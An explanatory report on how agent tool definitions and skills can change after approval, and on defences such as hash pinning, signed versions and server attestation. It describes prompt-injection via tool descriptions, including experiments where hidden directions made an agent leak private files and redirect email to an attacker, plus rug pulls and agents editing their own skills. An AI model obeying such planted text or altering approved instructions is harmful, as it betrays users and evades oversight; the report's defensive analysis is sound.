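# Keeping approved agent instructions intact after review and at runtime

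## How agents receive instructions, and how these can change after approval

An AI agent is a language model that acts by calling tools, which are programs that search a database, send an email or edit a file. It usually works with its user's permissions, so it can read, send or delete whatever the user can. Most agents get their tools from other people. A company connects its agent to a server that a software vendor runs, or a programmer downloads a folder of instructions from a public catalogue called a registry. Someone reviews and approves the material at that point. The agent may then rely on it for months, during which the supplier can change it.

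Software distributors have dealt with a version of this problem for decades. The problem is harder with agents because text that a programmer would treat as documentation steers what the agent does.

### What an agent reads before it acts

Two kinds of supplied text matter here. One is the skill, a folder that holds a file of explicit instructions named SKILL.md and, optionally, scripts. The agent opens the file when a task calls for it. A skill for expense reports might list the steps in order, give the company's rules on receipts and include a script that totals the columns.

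The other is the tool definition, which reaches the agent through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. The application the user runs is the host. It contains a separate client for each server, the program that offers the tools. People often use "client" to mean the host and client together. In an example from Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview*, the code editor Visual Studio Code is the host. It opens one client for the error-tracking service Sentry, whose server runs on Sentry's own platform, and another for a file-system server on the user's computer. MCP is very widely used, with close to half a billion downloads a month across its main development kits as of July 2026 (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

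Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) lists the fixed set of parts in a tool definition. Each definition has a name, a prose description and an input schema, which specifies in machine-readable form the arguments the tool accepts. A server may add a display title, icons, an output schema and annotations. The annotations include four yes-or-no hints, such as whether the tool only reads data or might destroy it. According to Model Context Protocol (2026), these are only hints, and clients must treat them as untrusted unless the server is trusted.

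A skill file can also declare which MCP servers it needs, according to a Model Context Protocol guide for client developers, and the host connects those servers when the agent invokes the skill. An edit to one text file can therefore bring in a new set of tool definitions. Servers can also deliver skill-like instructions through the protocol, using an optional extension called Skills over MCP.

### Why a tool description works as an instruction

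Changing a tool's description can change what an agent does, even if no code changes, because the description is part of the model's input. Hasan et al. (2026) describe the usual sequence, in which the client fetches the tool definitions from the server and puts them into the model's prompt with the user's request, and the model replies with the tool to call and the arguments to pass. By contrast, when a programmer reads a tool's documentation and writes code that uses the tool, later changes to the documentation don't affect how that code runs.

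*MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of 38 threats to the protocol, calls these text fields a "semantic attack surface". The protocol does not validate the description, which can hold any text, and each argument in the input schema can have its own description. Tool names and schemas are also in the prompt, as the paper notes, so its claim elsewhere that the model chooses tools solely by the description is overstated. This does not affect its main point, that a model trained to follow instructions tends to treat text in these fields as instructions, whoever wrote it.

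Invariant Labs brought this concern into the MCP debate on 1 April 2025 with its *MCP Security Notification* (2025). The company, which builds security software for agents, ran two experiments with Cursor, a popular AI code editor. In one, it set up a server with a tool that added two numbers. The tool's description also contained instructions about private files on the user's machine, and the agent opened those files and passed their contents to the server in an extra argument. Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but its dialog showed a simplified summary, and even the expanded view hid the sensitive part of the arguments.

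In the other experiment, Invariant Labs connected the agent to a trusted server that sends email and a malicious one that again offered a tool for adding numbers. The malicious tool's description included directions about email. The agent then sent every message to an address the attacker had chosen, even when the user had named a different recipient. It did not need to call the malicious tool, because the description was already in its prompt. These demonstrations used a single client, and Invariant Labs gave no success rates, so they show that the attack can work but not how often it does. The company also had a product to sell that addressed the problem. Still, the mechanism follows directly from how clients build prompts and is not specific to Cursor.

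### One connection, step by step

Under the current specification, which dates from 28 July 2026, a connection between a client and a server might run as follows.

1. The user installs the server by adding it to the client's configuration. Where a client offers one-click set-up for a server that will run on the user's own machine, the security guide from Model Context Protocol requires a consent dialog that shows the exact command, untruncated. What the user approves here is running a program.
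2. The client may ask what the server supports. One entry in the reply indicates whether the server will send notices when its list of tools changes.
3. The client requests the list of tools and receives the definitions, along with a figure for how long it may treat the list as fresh. In the official example this is five minutes.
4. The user approves the tools. The protocol prescribes no form for this, so one client may ask when the user adds the server and another before each call.
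5. The agent uses a tool. The client places the definitions in the prompt, the model picks one, and the client sends the server the tool's name and the arguments.
6. The server's operator changes something, and the server sends a notice that the list has changed. The notice does not identify the tool or the change.
7. The client requests the list again and receives the new definitions.

The call in step 5 contains the tool's name, the arguments and some technical metadata, but nothing to identify the version of the definition that the user approved. If the name stays the same, a call under the new definition looks just like a call under the old one.

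An approval could lapse at step 7, but it does not in the official walk-through. When a notice arrives, the sample code in the *Architecture overview* fetches the new list, updates the application's tools and, if a conversation is under way, informs the model of its new capabilities. It does all this without asking the user. Developers are not required to follow the example, but those new to the protocol are likely to copy it.

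The model may read a definition well after the client has fetched it. When many servers are connected, their definitions alone can fill much of the prompt, so the guide for client developers recommends loading each one only when a task needs it. In the guide's example, this reduces the number of tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) from about 150,000 to about 2,000. Loading definitions later also means that the text the model reads may come from a different listing than the text a person saw at approval.

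### What the specification requires when tools change

The MCP specification uses three capitalized words to show how binding a provision is. MUST marks an absolute requirement, SHOULD marks a recommendation that a developer may set aside for good reason, and MAY marks an option. Most of the provisions relevant to changed tools use SHOULD or MAY.

A server's set of tools MAY change over time. A server that has declared support for change notices SHOULD send one when its list of tools changes, but it need not declare that support. Model Context Protocol's *Subscriptions* (2026) also forbids servers from sending any type of notice that the client did not request. The protocol has had notices since its November 2024 specification (Model Context Protocol, 2024), but the July 2026 revision moved them to a single stream that clients opt into. The *Architecture overview* describes delivery as "best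 effort" and advises clients to poll as well.

The rule also leaves some doubt about what counts as a change. It applies when "the list of available tools changes", which could mean only that tools are added or removed. The *Architecture overview* includes modifications to existing tools, which is the sensible reading, but the overview is a guide and the rule itself is less explicit.

The revision also added the freshness figure from step 3. Under Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026), a client SHOULD treat its copy of the list as fresh for the stated time, then fetch a new one when it next needs the list. A change notice makes the copy stale at once. The figure is a hint, and the server may change its tools before the time is up. *TTL for List Results* (McCaffrey, 2026), the proposal behind the feature, gives three reasons for it: many clients and servers have trouble keeping a long-lived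 stream open, simple servers should not have to implement change notices, and a notice does not show how stable a list is. McCaffrey also considers a malicious server that sets a very long time so that clients keep an outdated list, and judges the risk minimal.

All of these mechanisms keep clients from working with an old list. This creates a problem for approvals, because the old copy is the one somebody reviewed, and faster updates bring the unreviewed text to the model sooner.

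The rules for tools do not require a client to compare a new definition with the approved one, show the user the difference or ask for approval again. The definition also has no field for a version number or fingerprint, which would make the comparison easy. The list of changes since November 2025, from Model Context Protocol (2026), does not address re-approval either. Under one new rule, the set of tools MUST NOT vary from one connection to the next, although it may still vary with the caller's permissions. This stops an honest server from accidentally showing different clients different lists, but a dishonest server can ignore the rule.

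Even the first approval is only weakly required. A draft overview of the Model Context Protocol specification states that hosts must obtain explicit consent before invoking any tool, but the "must" is in lower case, which makes it non-binding by the specification's own convention. The overview also acknowledges that the protocol cannot enforce such principles. The rules for tools state only that a human SHOULD be able to deny a call. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, argues that the July revision shifts more security work from the protocol to developers, because it abolished sessions and every request now stands alone. Kale is discussing other attacks, but the argument seems to apply here too. A developer who used to re-examine a server's tools at the start of each session now has to decide when to do it.

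### The gap between approval and use

Security engineers call the weakness in this arrangement a time-of-check to time-of-use gap. A program checks something and relies on it later, but it changes between the check and the use. Suppose a company's agent uses a tool to look up invoices.

| When | What happens |
|---|---|
| Monday 2 November 2026, 10:00 | An administrator reads the tool's definition and approves it. |
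| Monday to Thursday | The agent calls the tool 40 times. The definition stays as it was. |
| Friday 6 November, 09:00 | The supplier rewrites the description. |
| Friday, 09:03 | The client's copy of the list goes stale. On the next request the client fetches the new text and places it in the prompt. |
| Friday, 11:00 | The agent calls the tool for the 41st time. The client finds Monday's approval under the tool's name and lets the call through. |

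The gap between approval and the 41st call is 97 hours, from Monday at 10:00 to Friday at 11:00. The first 40 calls also had a gap, but it caused no harm because the text had not changed yet. If the client never requests approval again, the gap grows with every call, and Monday's approval ends up covering text that the administrator has never seen.

MCP's security guide applies the same term to the internet addresses that a client looks up. An attacker's domain can point to a harmless machine when the client checks it and to an internal one when the client connects. The guide suggests keeping the checked address and using it to connect. The equivalent for tools, called pinning, is to record the approved definition and compare later copies with it.

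### Harmful from the start, harmful later, or merely different

The type of failure in the invoice example depends on what the supplier did. Three situations need separate names because they call for different remedies.

The tool may already have been harmful when the administrator approved it. In both of Invariant Labs' experiments, the tool's description contained harmful directions from the start. Comparing the approved description with a later version would not reveal this problem, because the review had missed the harmful directions.

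A rug pull is a harmful change to a tool or server made after approval. Invariant Labs applied the term to a malicious server that changes a tool's description after the client has accepted it. It compared this to attackers uploading packages to PyPI, the main catalogue of Python software, and later modifying them. Invariant Labs explained the attack in its notice, but the notice included no test of one. Shen and colleagues also apply the term to changes in a tool's behaviour. This broader usage is better because a server can begin to misbehave without changing the tool's description. Their catalogue includes the rug pull, and it lists only threats for which they found documented evidence that somebody had carried them out, in a laboratory or in the wild.

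Drift is any change after approval, harmful or not. Every rug pull is drift, but suppliers also fix typing errors, add optional arguments or reword descriptions that models kept misreading. A client can detect that the text has changed, but not why. Even a well-meant rewording can lead an agent to use a tool in a way the administrator would have refused. Any method for keeping approvals valid has to handle both harmless drift and rug pulls, which arrive through the same channel and look much alike.

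### What a hash proves and what a signature proves

A content hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from exact bytes. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a 256-bit hash from text of any length, usually written as 64 characters. The same bytes always give the same hash, while changing even one letter gives a completely different one. Cryptographers design such functions so that nobody can feasibly find two texts with the same hash. If the client stores the hash of Monday's definition and compares it with the hash of Friday's, a match proves, for practical purposes, that the two are identical, and a mismatch proves that something changed, even if only a space. The comparison doesn't show who wrote the text or whether it is safe, so a harmful definition that the administrator approved on Monday will still match on Friday if it hasn't changed.

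A valid digital signature proves that someone with a particular private key signed exactly these bytes. The publisher keeps the private key secret and gives out a matching public key. Signing software uses the private key and the bytes (in practice, their hash) to produce the signature, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the bytes. A valid signature does not prove that the key belongs to the company named on the tool, which takes separate evidence. Nor does it prove that the publisher is honest, that nobody has stolen the key, or that the text is the version the administrator approved. If the supplier signs Friday's new description, the signature check correctly passes and the comparison with Monday's hash correctly fails.

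Shen and colleagues note that MCP doesn't require a cryptographic check of a server's identity or content, and that trust depends on the server's web address or its location on the user's disk. Anyone who wants to ensure that the content still matches what was approved has to add a safeguard, and people disagree about which one to use.

### Four views on keeping an approval valid

One view is that the client should ask for approval again after any change, so that Friday's new description isn't used until the administrator has read it. Another is that the client should trust the publisher and accept the new description if a known supplier has signed it as part of a proper release. A third is that the client should ask again only when a tool gains new powers, such as permission to send data where it could previously only read, and should accept rewordings without asking. The last is that the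 client should rely less on approved text and more on testing what the tool does and limiting what it can reach while it runs.

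## Asking again after any change: content hashes and pinning

On the simplest of the four views, an approval covers exactly the text that the administrator read, and changing a single word voids it. A good argument for this strictness is that any edit to a description can change what the agent does, and nobody can reliably tell from the edit alone whether it will. A client that accepted only harmless edits would need a judge to recognise them. If that judge is another language model, an attacker can write text that fools it. Bhardwaj (2026), in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*, notes this weakness in an existing scanner. Comparing two hashes involves no judgement, and the result doesn't depend on the supplier's honesty.

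A change in wording may also be the only visible sign of another change, since a supplier who alters what a tool does will often edit its description in the same release. A client that ignores wording changes will miss that sign.

*SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) provides some of the better evidence for pinning, although it proposes a different rule that asks for approval less often. It describes pinning as "simpler and sound". In its tests, pinning blocked all four staged attacks in which a server changed a tool's input schema after approval. Pinning also stopped all six real schema changes replayed from the release histories of public servers. However, it held up a harmless change and missed a server that began to behave differently without changing its definition, which no other rule tested caught either. The tests used a script that always obeyed the attacker in place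 of a model, so the results show what a client lets through, not how often a real agent would obey the attacker.

### From approval to mismatch, step by step

A client that pins tool definitions works roughly like this.

1. When the administrator approves a tool, the client rewrites the definition in a standard form. MCP sends definitions as JSON, a text format in which the parts of an object can come in any order, so one definition can arrive as several different strings of bytes. Sorting the parts by name removes that difference.
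2. The client computes a hash, usually SHA-256, of the standard form.
3. It stores the hash with the approval, under the server's identity and the tool's name. It also keeps the approved text, because nobody can recover a text from its hash and the administrator will want to see what changed.
4. Whenever the client fetches the list of tools, it repeats the first two steps for every definition and compares the new hash with the stored one.
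5. If they match, the approval stands and nobody has to do anything.
6. If they differ, the client withholds the tool, shows the administrator the old text beside the new, and asks. A yes replaces the stored hash and text.

Withholding a tool requires both hiding it from the model and refusing calls to it, as Ameur and colleagues' prototype does with suspended tools. Refusing calls is not enough because, in Invariant Labs' email experiment, a tool's malicious description affected the agent even though the agent never called that tool.

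A new tool has no stored hash, so the client has to ask for approval. The same goes for a renamed tool, which the comparison shows as one tool removed and another added.

The check should also run in the host, where it covers the same text that the model will read. A separate program that fetches its own copy of the tool list may receive different text. *MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) sorts attacks on the protocol by who is best placed to stop them, and it singles out the host, which sees both the tool schemas and what the model is about to do before anything irreversible happens.

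The check also depends on which version the client compares against. The client in Zeph, an open-source agent, hashes each tool's name, description and input schema, and compares the hashes with those from the previous connection when it reconnects. This catches changes between sessions, but the last version the client received may not be the one somebody approved, and a user who misses the warning once may not get it again.

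Zeph is also a counterexample to the claim in Shen and colleagues' threat catalogue that clients do not store or verify hashes of approved definitions. Shen and colleagues do recommend the procedure above, which is to store the hashes and require explicit approval again when the version changes.

### A one-word edit

Take the invoice tool from the earlier timeline. In standard form, the definition that the administrator approved on Monday might read:

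```
{"description":"Finds an invoice by its number.","inputSchema":{"properties":{"number":{"type":"string"}},"required":["number"],"type":"object"},"name":"find_invoice"}
```

On Friday the supplier changes "an invoice" to "one invoice", perhaps because models kept calling the tool with several at a time. Nothing else changes, but the two hashes no longer match.

At 09:03 on Friday the client fetches the new text, finds the mismatch and withholds the tool. If the administrator is at work, they see on the screen that one word has been replaced by another and approve the change in a few seconds, and the 41st call goes ahead at 11:00. If the administrator is away until Monday, the one-word change stops the agent from looking up invoices for three days.

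If the supplier had instead added a sentence about private files, the client would have done the same thing, and the administrator would have seen the sentence before it reached the model.

Now suppose the supplier updates the server's software without changing the content, and the server starts sending the name before the description. The bytes it sends are different, but the sorted form is the same, so the hash matches and the client doesn't ask for approval again.

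### What the hash has to cover

A hash reveals changes only in the fields it covers. If the client hashes only the description, the supplier can add an argument to the input schema, such as a web address to which the tool sends its results, without changing the hash. The client would also miss changes to the argument descriptions inside the schema. Hashing only the schema would miss changes to the tool's main description, which is where Invariant Labs put the harmful directions both times.

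Implementations differ in what they hash. FastMCP, a toolkit for building MCP servers, leaves the choice to the developer and presents the tool description as an optional addition for detecting "documentation drift". That is a poor default for agents, which act on the description, though it would be reasonable for ordinary software, where nothing acts on the documentation. DataStax's *MCP trust (toolprint)* hashes the prompts and resources that a server advertises as well as its tools.

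The cautious choice is to hash the whole definition, including the annotations. If a client skips confirmation for tools marked as read-only, for instance, a change to that mark is worth detecting. Hashing the whole definition also causes more interruptions. In the release histories that Ameur and colleagues examined, pinning whole definitions would have led to 2,004 approval requests, compared with 1,197 for input schemas alone.

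For a skill, the hash should cover the whole folder. Besides SKILL.md, the folder may hold scripts in any language the system can run, data files, templates, configuration files, and further instruction files that SKILL.md refers to by name (Li et al., 2026, *Towards Secure Agent Skills*). In the expense-report skill, somebody could change the script that totals the columns so that it does something quite different, and a hash of SKILL.md would still match. Even a hash of the whole folder doesn't cover what the instructions tell the agent to fetch from elsewhere.

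### mcp-scan: a pin on the description, later removed

Ten days after its April 2025 warning about poisoned tool descriptions, Invariant Labs released a scanner, MCP-Scan. Its announcement, *Introducing MCP-Scan* (2025), lists a "Tool Pinning" feature that hashes each tool and alerts the user if the description changes after approval.

The design was limited from the start because, according to Invariant Labs' *MCP-Scan* documentation, the basic scan runs only when the user launches it. A user who scans on Monday and again a week later learns of Friday's change three days late. The scanner also opens its own connection to each server and hashes the list it receives there. A dishonest server could send the client a different list.

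Ameur and colleagues found a more serious gap in version 0.4.2 of the scanner, which hashed only a tool's description and not its schema. They ran it against a test server that changed a file-reading tool partway through a session. The changed tool dropped a restriction that had kept it inside a sandbox and added an argument for a web address, but its name and description stayed the same, so the scanner gave no warning. The scanner also used the hash function MD5, for which cryptographers have been able to construct colliding inputs since 2004, though this mattered less than the missing schema.

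The program later lost its pinning feature. The security company Snyk bought Invariant Labs and renamed the program Agent Scan, and Ameur and colleagues traced the removal of pinning to version 0.4.6. Snyk's package page for that version describes a scanner for prompt injections, malware and similar threats. Neither that page nor Snyk's README for the project mentions pinning or gives a reason for removing it, so the removal is weak evidence about whether pinning works. Agent Scan instead checks the current text for signs of harm, whether or not the text has changed, so a new description that looks innocent will pass even if nobody has approved it.

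### Vercel's optional drift check

Vercel, a web application host, makes the AI SDK, a toolkit for building AI features into products. In July 2026 it added two functions for detecting changes to tools. According to the release note, *ai@7.0.19*, one function records a set of tools when they are trusted, and the other compares later copies with that record before the definitions reach the model.

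The source code, which the security company Socket reproduces in its comparison of the two releases, closely follows the procedure above. The first function takes each tool's description, input schema and title, sorts the parts by name and computes a SHA-256 hash. The second compares two sets of hashes and returns three lists of tool names: added, removed and changed.

The choice of fields closes the gap in mcp-scan, but the hash still leaves out annotations and the output schema. The sorting also has a small flaw, because it reorders the keys of an object but not the items in a list. A server that lists the same two required arguments in the opposite order will therefore trigger a report, even though their order has no meaning.

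The toolkit leaves it to the programmer to call the functions, store the first set of hashes and decide what to do about a mismatch. The functions return the names of changed tools but not the differences, so an application must keep its own copy of the old text to show it beside the new. Ameur and colleagues confirmed by testing that an application silently accepts the changed tool if it does none of this. The check is sound within its limits, but it protects only people whose applications use it.

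Vercel's *Addressing security and quality issues with MCP tools in AI Agent* (2025) describes a stricter approach, in which a command-line program copies a server's tool definitions into static code that the programmer keeps with the rest of the application. The model reads this copy, so a new description on the server doesn't reach the prompt until somebody regenerates the code. Vercel's reasons include cost and quality as well as security, since even a server that nobody has attacked can change its tools without warning. If the supplier changes the input schema, calls based on the old copy may fail and cause an outage, though many companies would prefer a visible failure to a silent change.

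DataStax's tool is modeled on the lockfiles that package managers use to record the exact packages in a project. It keeps the hashes in a file under version control, so when a server's definitions change, the team sees a diff to review. A programmer who reviews changes anyway then decides whether to approve the new definitions, which seems better than asking a user in the middle of a task.

### Skills that may not change while in use

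A skill usually sits on the user's own disk, so the client has all the files and can hash them completely. But the agent can often write to that disk, which means changes after approval can come from the agent as well as the supplier. An agent that has misread its task, or picked up hostile instructions from a web page, could edit its own skill.

*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026) proposes that the software running an agent treat every skill as untrusted code until somebody has verified it. Until then, a person must confirm each action that can't be undone, such as sending an email or deleting a remote file. Once a skill has passed adversarial tests, it no longer needs confirmation for the irreversible actions it declared in advance. This permission is tied to the hash of the tested version, so any edit to the content voids it.

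A loaded skill must not change during a session. If the agent tries to modify it, whether by editing the file or indirectly, the runtime treats the attempt as an irreversible action and asks a human operator to decide. It then logs the operator's decision and the content hashes from before and after the edit, even if the operator refuses. If the operator approves, the edit produces a new skill, which someone must verify again before the next session.

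The rule is strict because verified status carries privileges. An agent could otherwise load a well-tested skill, rewrite it in place and keep the original's privileges. Without the log, investigators might never learn that the text had changed.

Metere, who works at Enclawed, drew these rules from the company's open-source software and supports this one more by argument than by experiment. The paper's largest test, of 27,000 simulated runs, concerned a different safeguard, which compares the log with what changed on disk. That safeguard caught every fault Metere planted and raised no false alarms, but it checks only which file changed and by what kind of operation, not the content. If an operator approved one edit to SKILL.md and the agent wrote a different one to the same file, the log would still match the change on disk. The content hashes can expose that substitution, provided somebody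 compares them with the approved text.

The stored hashes need protection too, because anyone who can rewrite them can make any version match. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) describes a system that installs agent instructions only if their hash matches the one in a registry, and that adds a keyed hash to its own lockfile to reveal tampering. By default, it derives the key from the lockfile's location on the disk. According to the paper, this catches accidents, such as a bad merge, but not a hostile program running as the same user, which could read the key and forge the hash. An agent usually runs with the user's permissions, so the keyed hash offers little protection against an agent that edits the lockfile.

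### A bad first copy

Pinning assumes that the first version deserved its approval. Security engineers call this trust on first use. For example, SSH, which administrators use to log in to remote machines, records a machine's key at the first connection and warns if a later key differs. If an impostor answers the first connection, SSH records the impostor's key without warning the user.

Similarly, a client that pinned either of Invariant Labs' poisoned tool descriptions would have raised an alarm only when the supplier removed the harmful directions.

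The risk of pinning malware depends on where a skill comes from. Bhardwaj reports that in early 2026 Koi Security found 341 malicious skills among the 2,857 (about 12%) then listed on the marketplace of OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework. The operators of one campaign had published nearly all of them as malware. Bhardwaj also cites a scan of 98,380 skills from several platforms, in which researchers confirmed 157 (about 0.16%) as malicious.

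Pinning is still worth doing despite this objection, but it is only as good as the first review. The comment in Vercel's code therefore advises recording the hashes at a first connection that a human has reviewed. If a client records them automatically and nobody reads the text, the hashes can show only that an unreviewed tool hasn't changed. Checking a download against a registry's hash, as the installer in *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* does, catches a copy that was altered in transit, but it doesn't help if the registry's own copy is bad.

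### False alarms from mismatched normalisation

If two programs apply the standard form from the first step in slightly different ways, they will compute different hashes for the same text, and the client will report a change that never happened.

*Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) describes a scanner that judges the short descriptions in the official MCP registry and stores the SHA-256 hash of each text it has judged. In July 2026, Bharti checked 18,543 of these hashes against the registry's current text and found 781 mismatches. Of those, 34 were false because the scanner had stripped blank space from the ends of each description before hashing it, and the comparison program had not.

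The other 747 were real, which is a fair reason to check for changes. In 368 cases, the publisher had changed the text after the scanner judged it. In the remaining 379, the scanner had read an outdated copy of the registry, so it judged text that the publisher had already replaced. Bharti recommends reviewing a description again as soon as its hash changes. These descriptions are registry entries of at most 100 characters, not the tool descriptions that a model reads, so the proportions may differ for tool descriptions.

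At a false alarm rate of 34 in 781, an administrator would occasionally see a request to approve a change between two texts that look identical. Normalising the text more aggressively before hashing would be unsafe, because a supplier could alter whatever the client discards and the hash would stay the same. Bharti advises anyone who recomputes a stored hash to reproduce the original program's normalisation exactly or to call that program's own code.

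## Trusting a known publisher: signed and versioned definitions

Pinning requires a new approval after any change to a tool's definition, whether a long-trusted vendor edited one word or a stranger rewrote the whole tool. With digital signatures, an administrator can decide once to accept whatever a particular supplier releases. If that supplier updates the description of an invoice tool on a Friday and the signature is valid, the agent can keep looking up invoices over the weekend without anyone approving the edit.

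Approval now rests on the publisher instead of the text. People already install phone and browser updates this way. They don't read the changes, and they rely on a company that has signed the update and has something to lose. Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues (2025) point out in *Systematization of Knowledge* that browser extensions and the package catalogues npm and PyPI began as very open systems, and that malicious packages pushed their operators towards stronger signing and publisher checks. They expect MCP to need similar controls.

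A signature also helps with the first copy, where pinning is weakest. Pinning alone can't show whether a tool labelled with the supplier's name came from the supplier, but a client that already holds the supplier's public key can reject an impostor's tool before anyone approves it.

### ETDI, step by step

*ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) proposes an Enhanced Tool Definition Interface, which adds signatures to MCP tool definitions. It is meant to stop rug pulls and tools that impersonate other tools.

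1. The publisher creates a pair of keys and makes the public one available to clients.
2. The publisher writes a definition with the tool's name, description, input and output schemas, version number and required permissions, and signs all of it.
3. When the client discovers the tool, it checks the signature before showing the tool to the user or the model.
4. The client looks up the definition that the user last approved and compares the version numbers. If they are equal, it also compares the hashes of the content.
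5. The client asks for approval if the tool is new, if the version is higher than the approved one, or if the content has changed under the same version number.
6. After a yes, it stores the version, the hash and the permissions.

Suppose the administrator approved version 1.0 of the invoice tool on Monday.

| What the client receives on Friday | What it does |
|---|---|
| Version 1.0, same content, valid signature | Uses the tool without asking |
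| Version 1.0, different content, valid signature | Logs possible tampering and asks |
| Version 1.1, valid signature | Asks |
| Version 0.9, valid signature | Logs a warning; the client's policy decides |
| Any version, with a bad signature or none | Hides the tool, warns the user or blocks it, depending on policy |

Under ETDI, any change to a definition requires a new signed version, and the client asks for approval of every new version, even from a known supplier. ETDI therefore interrupts people at least as often as pinning whole definitions does. The one-word edit would still hold up the invoice tool until Monday, but the administrator would have proof of who wrote the new text. To ask less often, a client would have to keep the signature check but accept higher versions without approval, which is a purer form of trusting the publisher.

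Different content under the same version number is more suspicious than an ordinary upgrade. The signature is valid, so someone with the publisher's key has signed two different texts as version 1.0. The publisher may have been careless, or may be trying to avoid the approval request that a new version would trigger.

Bhatt and colleagues use "tool poisoning" to mean impersonation, while Invariant Labs used it for harmful directions in a tool's description. ETDI handles impersonation well, but if a publisher signs a description that contains harmful directions, the signature check passes and the user has to spot them.

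### Server code, access tokens and old versions

A signed definition doesn't reveal changes to the code on the provider's server, as one of the paper's examples shows. A user approves a tool called Daily Wallpaper, which needs permission to use the internet and change the desktop picture. Weeks later the provider alters the server code, and the tool starts searching the user's documents for financial terms and uploading what it finds. The definition is unchanged and still "v1.0", so its signature and hash still match.

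ETDI partly addresses this problem by letting the publisher include a hash of the API contract for the service behind the tool in the signed definition. An API contract is a machine-readable document, often in the OpenAPI format, that lists a service's operations and the data each one takes and returns. If the service later gains an operation, the contract and its hash change, so the definition needs a new version and the client asks for approval again.

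This works best with honest publishers. The contract describes an interface, so a publisher can change what the code does with an invoice number while accepting and returning the same fields. The publisher also computes the hash, so a dishonest one can leave the old value in place. For Daily Wallpaper, the extra hash would help only if the new behaviour appeared in the contract and the publisher reported it.

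In another variant, ETDI uses OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard for granting one program limited access to another through tokens. An identity provider, an organisation that runs log-ins, issues a signed token that names the tool, its version and its permissions. The client checks that the token matches the definition and came from a provider it trusts. The client then only has to track a few identity providers instead of a key for every publisher, and a provider can withdraw a tool's credentials in one place. However, a break-in at one identity provider could affect every tool it issues tokens for.

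Signing alone doesn't prevent a rollback to an older, flawed version. Suppose version 1.0 of the invoice tool leaked customers' names and version 1.1 fixed this. Anyone who controls what the client downloads could offer version 1.0 again, and its signature would still be valid. ETDI's client logs a warning and leaves it to policy whether to allow, flag or block the older version. In the paper's simplified code, the client stores the old definition as the approved one after the warning, without asking the user. A developer who copied that code without adding a policy would have no protection against a rollback. Blocking every old version would be too strict, because suppliers sometimes withdraw a bad release and return to the previous one, but the client could ask the user to approve a downgrade, as it does for an upgrade.

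Bhatt and colleagues support ETDI with a security analysis and a link to a prototype in one author's copy of MCP's Python development kit. They report no measurements of how many attacks it stops, how long the checks take or how people respond to repeated questions, though they list latency, key management and the design of re-approval among the difficulties. Their argument is convincing for impersonation and altered definitions, but much less so for changed server code.

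### Keys, current releases and public logs

Every signature check depends on having the right public key. If a client downloads the key from the same source as the tool, whoever takes over that source can replace both. ETDI suggests shipping keys with the host application, running a trusted key registry, or using a certificate hierarchy like the one browsers use, and leaves the choice to others. The publisher also needs a way to revoke a leaked key so that clients stop accepting it. In a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, Sharif proposes signing complete MCP tool definitions and using five levels of trust. Only the highest level includes checking for revocation.

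The Update Framework, which security researchers introduced in 2010, protects against both stolen keys and the reuse of old releases. The publisher signs small metadata files alongside the packages to identify the current release and set expiry dates. A client that has seen metadata for version 1.1 refuses version 1.0, even if its signature is valid. If an attacker keeps serving last month's metadata to hide a security fix, the client can detect this once the metadata expires. The framework also divides signing among several keys and can require more than one for the most important decisions, so someone who steals a single key can't change everything.

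*Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues, 2026) describes how this would work in MCP. The publisher would sign each release, metadata in the style of The Update Framework would identify the current one, and the host would pin the publisher's key and verify every later release. This fills a gap in ETDI, which recognises an old version by comparing it with one the user approved earlier. A first-time user has no earlier approval to compare, and so needs the publisher's signed metadata to tell which release is current.

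Sigstore removes the need for long-lived signing keys, which publishers tend to lose or leak. As *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) explains, the publisher logs in with an existing identity, such as the one GitHub gives to an automated build. Sigstore's Fulcio service issues a short-lived certificate for that identity, the publisher signs the release, and Rekor, a public transparency log, records the signature. The client checks the log and the identity instead of managing a set of keys. However, a thief who takes over the publisher's account can still get a certificate.

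A transparency log is a public, append-only record that makes secret signing risky. If a thief signed a special version of the invoice tool for one customer, the signature would have to appear in the log before a client that checks the log accepted it, and the supplier could find it there. However, someone has to monitor the log, and the log doesn't prevent anyone from installing the tool in the meantime. The log also doesn't record how a file reached the user. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* points out that the same file has the same signature on two registries, so the log can't show which one supplied it.

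Other signed records document how a publisher made the file. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) describes two: in-toto, which lets a client check that the expected sequence of steps produced a release, and SLSA, which uses the same format to record details of the build. These records can expose a release built from altered source on a private machine, but they would show no problem if the source in the official repository was itself harmful.

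*The AGNTCY Agent Directory Service* (2025) describes a directory of agents that keeps signatures in separate files, so a publisher and an independent auditor can both sign a record without altering it. Clients can require a particular issuer or proof that a signature is in the log. An auditor's signature would give an administrator something to rely on besides the publisher's reputation, but the directory makes signing optional.

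### Checking a live server's identity

The systems above mostly sign files, but many MCP servers run on the supplier's machines, so the client may never receive a package to verify. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) proposes checking the server when the client connects. The server publishes a short signed document at a fixed address on its site, giving its identity, publisher, version and clearance level (the most sensitive class of data it may handle).

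Before the first tool call, the host fetches the document and verifies its signature against keys that the organisation has pinned. Each key is valid only for certain kinds of server. For example, if a hospital trusts a signer only for servers that handle internal memos, that signer can't approve a server that handles patient records, even with a valid signature. The document may also name the web addresses from which it is valid, so that another server can't reuse it.

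Even after admitting a server, the host refuses any tool that isn't on its closed list for that server. The system began as a way to connect an agent to Google's Gmail server so that the agent could search messages and draft replies but not delete the mailbox.

The signed document contains no tool definitions. If the supplier rewrites the invoice tool's description but keeps its name, the document remains valid and the tool stays on the list. Metere says so explicitly and leaves detecting such changes to a separate monitor, which would store its approved copies of the definitions under the server's verified identity. This division makes sense because a monitor that doesn't know which server it is watching could record an impostor's tools as the approved ones.

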